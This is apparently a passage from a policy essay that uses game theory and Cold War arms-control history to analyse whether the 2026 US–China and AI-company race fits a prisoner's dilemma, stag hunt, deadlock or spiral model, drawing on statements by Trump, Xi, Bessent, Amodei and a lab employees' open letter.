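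Trump cited the American lead as a reason to continue. A president with stag hunt preferences would have said that the United States must continue because China would not stop. If Trump meant what he said, then by the test used on the SALT papers he preferred a lead (T) to mutual restraint (R), which rules out the stag hunt.

It is harder to tell whether he also prefers the race to mutual restraint, which would make the game a deadlock. His stated beliefs that America is well ahead and that the danger is imaginary would both give him reason to. In the LessWrong model, with disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, a country with even odds of winning prefers a pause to a race if there is any danger. A country with a 75 percent chance of winning prefers the race if it thinks the chance of disaster is below about 5 percent.

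He also did not complain that China would cheat, so on the public evidence, a lack of monitoring is not keeping Washington from agreeing to a pause.

There are two reasons for caution. Nobody has reported a Chinese offer of an equal, verifiable pause, so Trump has not had to choose between that and a race. Other members of his government also give different reasons for the same policy. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said were being used in cyberattacks. His argument is about safety, as was the Soviet officers' belief that parity was too fragile to rely on. A government that feels safe only when it is ahead will also refuse equal limits, but evidence that its rival was peaceful, or good defences against cyberattack, might eventually lead it to prefer them.

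### What does Beijing want?

Xi's public statements are friendlier to cooperation. At the White House he said the two countries might compete on AI but could cooperate even more, and should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This is also a request to lift the restrictions that keep China from buying the best American chips.

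Xi did not say that China would slow down if the United States did. Lonergan notes that one goal of China's latest five-year plan is to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. She also cites a warning in a 2021 Chinese paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. A government can want the lead in a technology and also fear an accident with it.

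The Straits Times contrasts China's strict AI laws on content and data with American opposition to new rules. But a rule about what a chatbot may tell users doesn't limit how capable the system can become. Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI partly as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. That gives Chinese leaders a reason to control the technology whatever the Americans do, so the domestic laws are weak evidence that they would accept a mutual limit.

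Beijing may care more about the form a limit takes than about whether to accept limits at all. In 1967 Moscow would not discuss a freeze that kept it behind, but it became willing after catching up in missiles. If Xi thinks as Kosygin did, he could reject a pause today and accept one once China has caught up, without changing his preferences.

### The companies ask for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported that it had more than 1,200 signatures within a day, from staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 and named OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as one of the signatories.

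The open letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but it does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this kind of pressure a prisoner's dilemma. But refusing to slow down alone shows only that a company ranks P above S, which it would also do in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even after all its rivals had stopped, and the letter doesn't address that case. The request for monitoring tools doesn't settle the question either, because monitoring can deter companies that would cheat or reassure companies that fear others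 will. The signatories are also employees, most of whom don't decide what their companies build.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is one of the people who do decide. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. If each of them would slow down once the others did, the American companies are in a stag hunt. But Amodei's plan relied on regulating the industry, which suggests that he did not expect promises to be enough.

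His position on China is different. Anthropic has long argued that if careful companies do not build powerful AI, authoritarian governments may control it. In July, Amodei called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger one's outputs, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Willison quotes him on the risk of such governments building models "more powerful than those built by the US". This is a fear of S. It fits a stag hunt if Amodei would accept verified equality with China, and a prisoner's dilemma if he would insist on a lead even if equality could be verified. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reads him as wanting an overwhelming advantage and asks how China would react if the United States obtained one.

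Company statements also have commercial uses. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In 1958 Bethe's panel had expected a test ban to protect an American lead, and a slowdown could similarly protect the leading AI company. A leader's request for restraint is therefore weaker evidence of its preferences than the same request from a company that is behind, though this doesn't make Amodei insincere.

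At the other extreme, Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI arms control would be a disastrous mistake. If they would reject even a treaty that China kept, they are assuming a deadlock. If they object only because they expect China to cheat, the game could still be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and the remedy would be better monitoring.

| Position | Ranking it suggests | Game it assumes |
|---|---|---|
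| Trump: keep the lead, no brakes | T above R | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
| Bessent: a lead is the best defence | T above R, because equality is unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
| Xi: cooperate more than compete | R above P, if sincere; T unknown | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
| Employees' letter | R above P, and P above S | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
| Amodei on other American companies | R above P | Stag hunt, or a prisoner's dilemma that regulation could solve |
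| Amodei on China | S is very bad | Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma |
| Dodge and Hochberg | P above any treaty | Deadlock, unless the objection is to cheating |

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, whereas most of the formal models treat it as a fixed number. If he is right, safety research could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the LessWrong model, cutting the chance of disaster from 20 to 5 percent has this effect because it makes racing alone attractive again, though it also makes everyone who races better off.

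### Is it a spiral?

Many people close to the subject think suspicion is driving the competition. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) found that each country sees the other as the problem. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and feared that governments worried about falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks.

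Some decisions fit this picture. Before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). China denies copying American models. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy under licence. Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips.

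This looks like action and reaction, in which American controls push China towards self-sufficiency and self-sufficiency makes later controls less effective. But Beijing might have wanted its own chip industry anyway. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it would avoid American chips if it feared being cut off, and a 70 percent chance if it only wanted to support Chinese manufacturers. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally likely, and then saw few Chinese orders for American chips, should raise the probability of fear from 50 percent to only 56 percent.

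The spiral model also requires a mistake about motives, and it is hard to find one here. When an American president says he wants to stay ahead because the winner takes everything, Beijing has good grounds to think Washington wants superiority. If Chinese companies did copy American models on a large scale, American officials were not mistaken about that either. The new chip rules may also have had other causes. They came amid spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, and Bessent had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary over chip policy.

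Relations between Trump and Xi were warm in 2026, which does not fit a spiral. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they extended a trade truce to January 2027 and planned a fourth meeting for December, and that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. These gestures were easy to make and are weak evidence about AI. Still, the competition intensified during this period, as one would expect if at least one side simply wants to win. The evidence for a spiral is stronger in public argument than in any known decision by either government.

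### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear weapons cost both superpowers money, which gave even mistrustful officials a reason to talk. AI is a general-purpose technology that earns money. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Axios reported in July that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to AI. A limit on AI may therefore require both countries to give up some benefits even if both comply, which lowers R and makes deadlock more likely than it was over missiles. Such a limit is also harder to define, because the armed forces can use the same systems to choose targets and to do office work.

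The United States and China may want different things from AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* discusses how far their AI strategies differ. If one government mainly wants the most capable system and the other mainly wants AI in wide use, a pause in frontier development would set the first back a lot and the second only a little.

Private companies are players in their own right, with no close Cold War equivalent. During the Cold War, arms makers and generals often resisted limits that political leaders were considering. In 2026 several heads of American companies asked for a slower race, and the president declined. Each company has several rivals, so it needs more trust in each of them to hold back. Suppose a company will slow down only if there is at least an even chance that all four of its rivals will too. If the rivals decide independently, the company must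 be 84 percent sure of each. A law could solve this problem among the American companies by binding them all. But a government that thinks China will keep racing would see such a law as choosing S.

The rivals are also unequal in different ways. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, yet he and Amodei both treat Chinese models as powerful enough to be dangerous. The superpowers had a similar problem in SALT, where one led in launchers and the other in warheads. A cap on computing power at present levels would preserve the American advantage, so China might find a limit on model capability more acceptable, since it would restrict whichever country was ahead.

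The superpowers' ability to retaliate limited how much a nuclear lead was worth. Nobody has shown that anything comparable limits the value of an AI lead. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If a marginal advantage would not do this, falling behind is tolerable and restraint needs little trust. China and the United States can still destroy each other with nuclear weapons, so an AI lead would be decisive only if it overcame that deterrent. Officials who believe it could overcome the deterrent will act as if S were catastrophic, whether or not they are right.

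Satellites made missile silos easy to count, and the count stayed reliable for years. By contrast, in Gan's model, published in November 2026, monitoring that is adequate when an AI pause begins becomes inadequate as computing power grows. The best time to agree on a limit would therefore be early, as with MIRV.

### What nobody outside can know

The public record in 1955 did not show what American officials wanted, and some of the private papers stayed secret for decades. No comparable papers are available for 2026. Outsiders don't know whether Trump would refuse a pause he was sure China would keep, or whether Xi would give up a lead he could have.

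The companies' preferences are equally uncertain. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei in public, but agreeing requires no sacrifice until someone delays a model that a rival is about to match. Amodei's November essay lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken. These are evidence of its preferences to the extent that a company determined to win would not have taken them.

Public statements can mislead in either direction. Lawmakers and the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace, so Trump had less to gain by pretending to oppose limits than Dulles had by pretending to support them. That makes Trump's refusal somewhat more credible than a promise to cooperate would have been. But he had more meetings with Xi ahead, and a president who hopes to win concessions in exchange for restraint has good reason to say he doesn't want limits.
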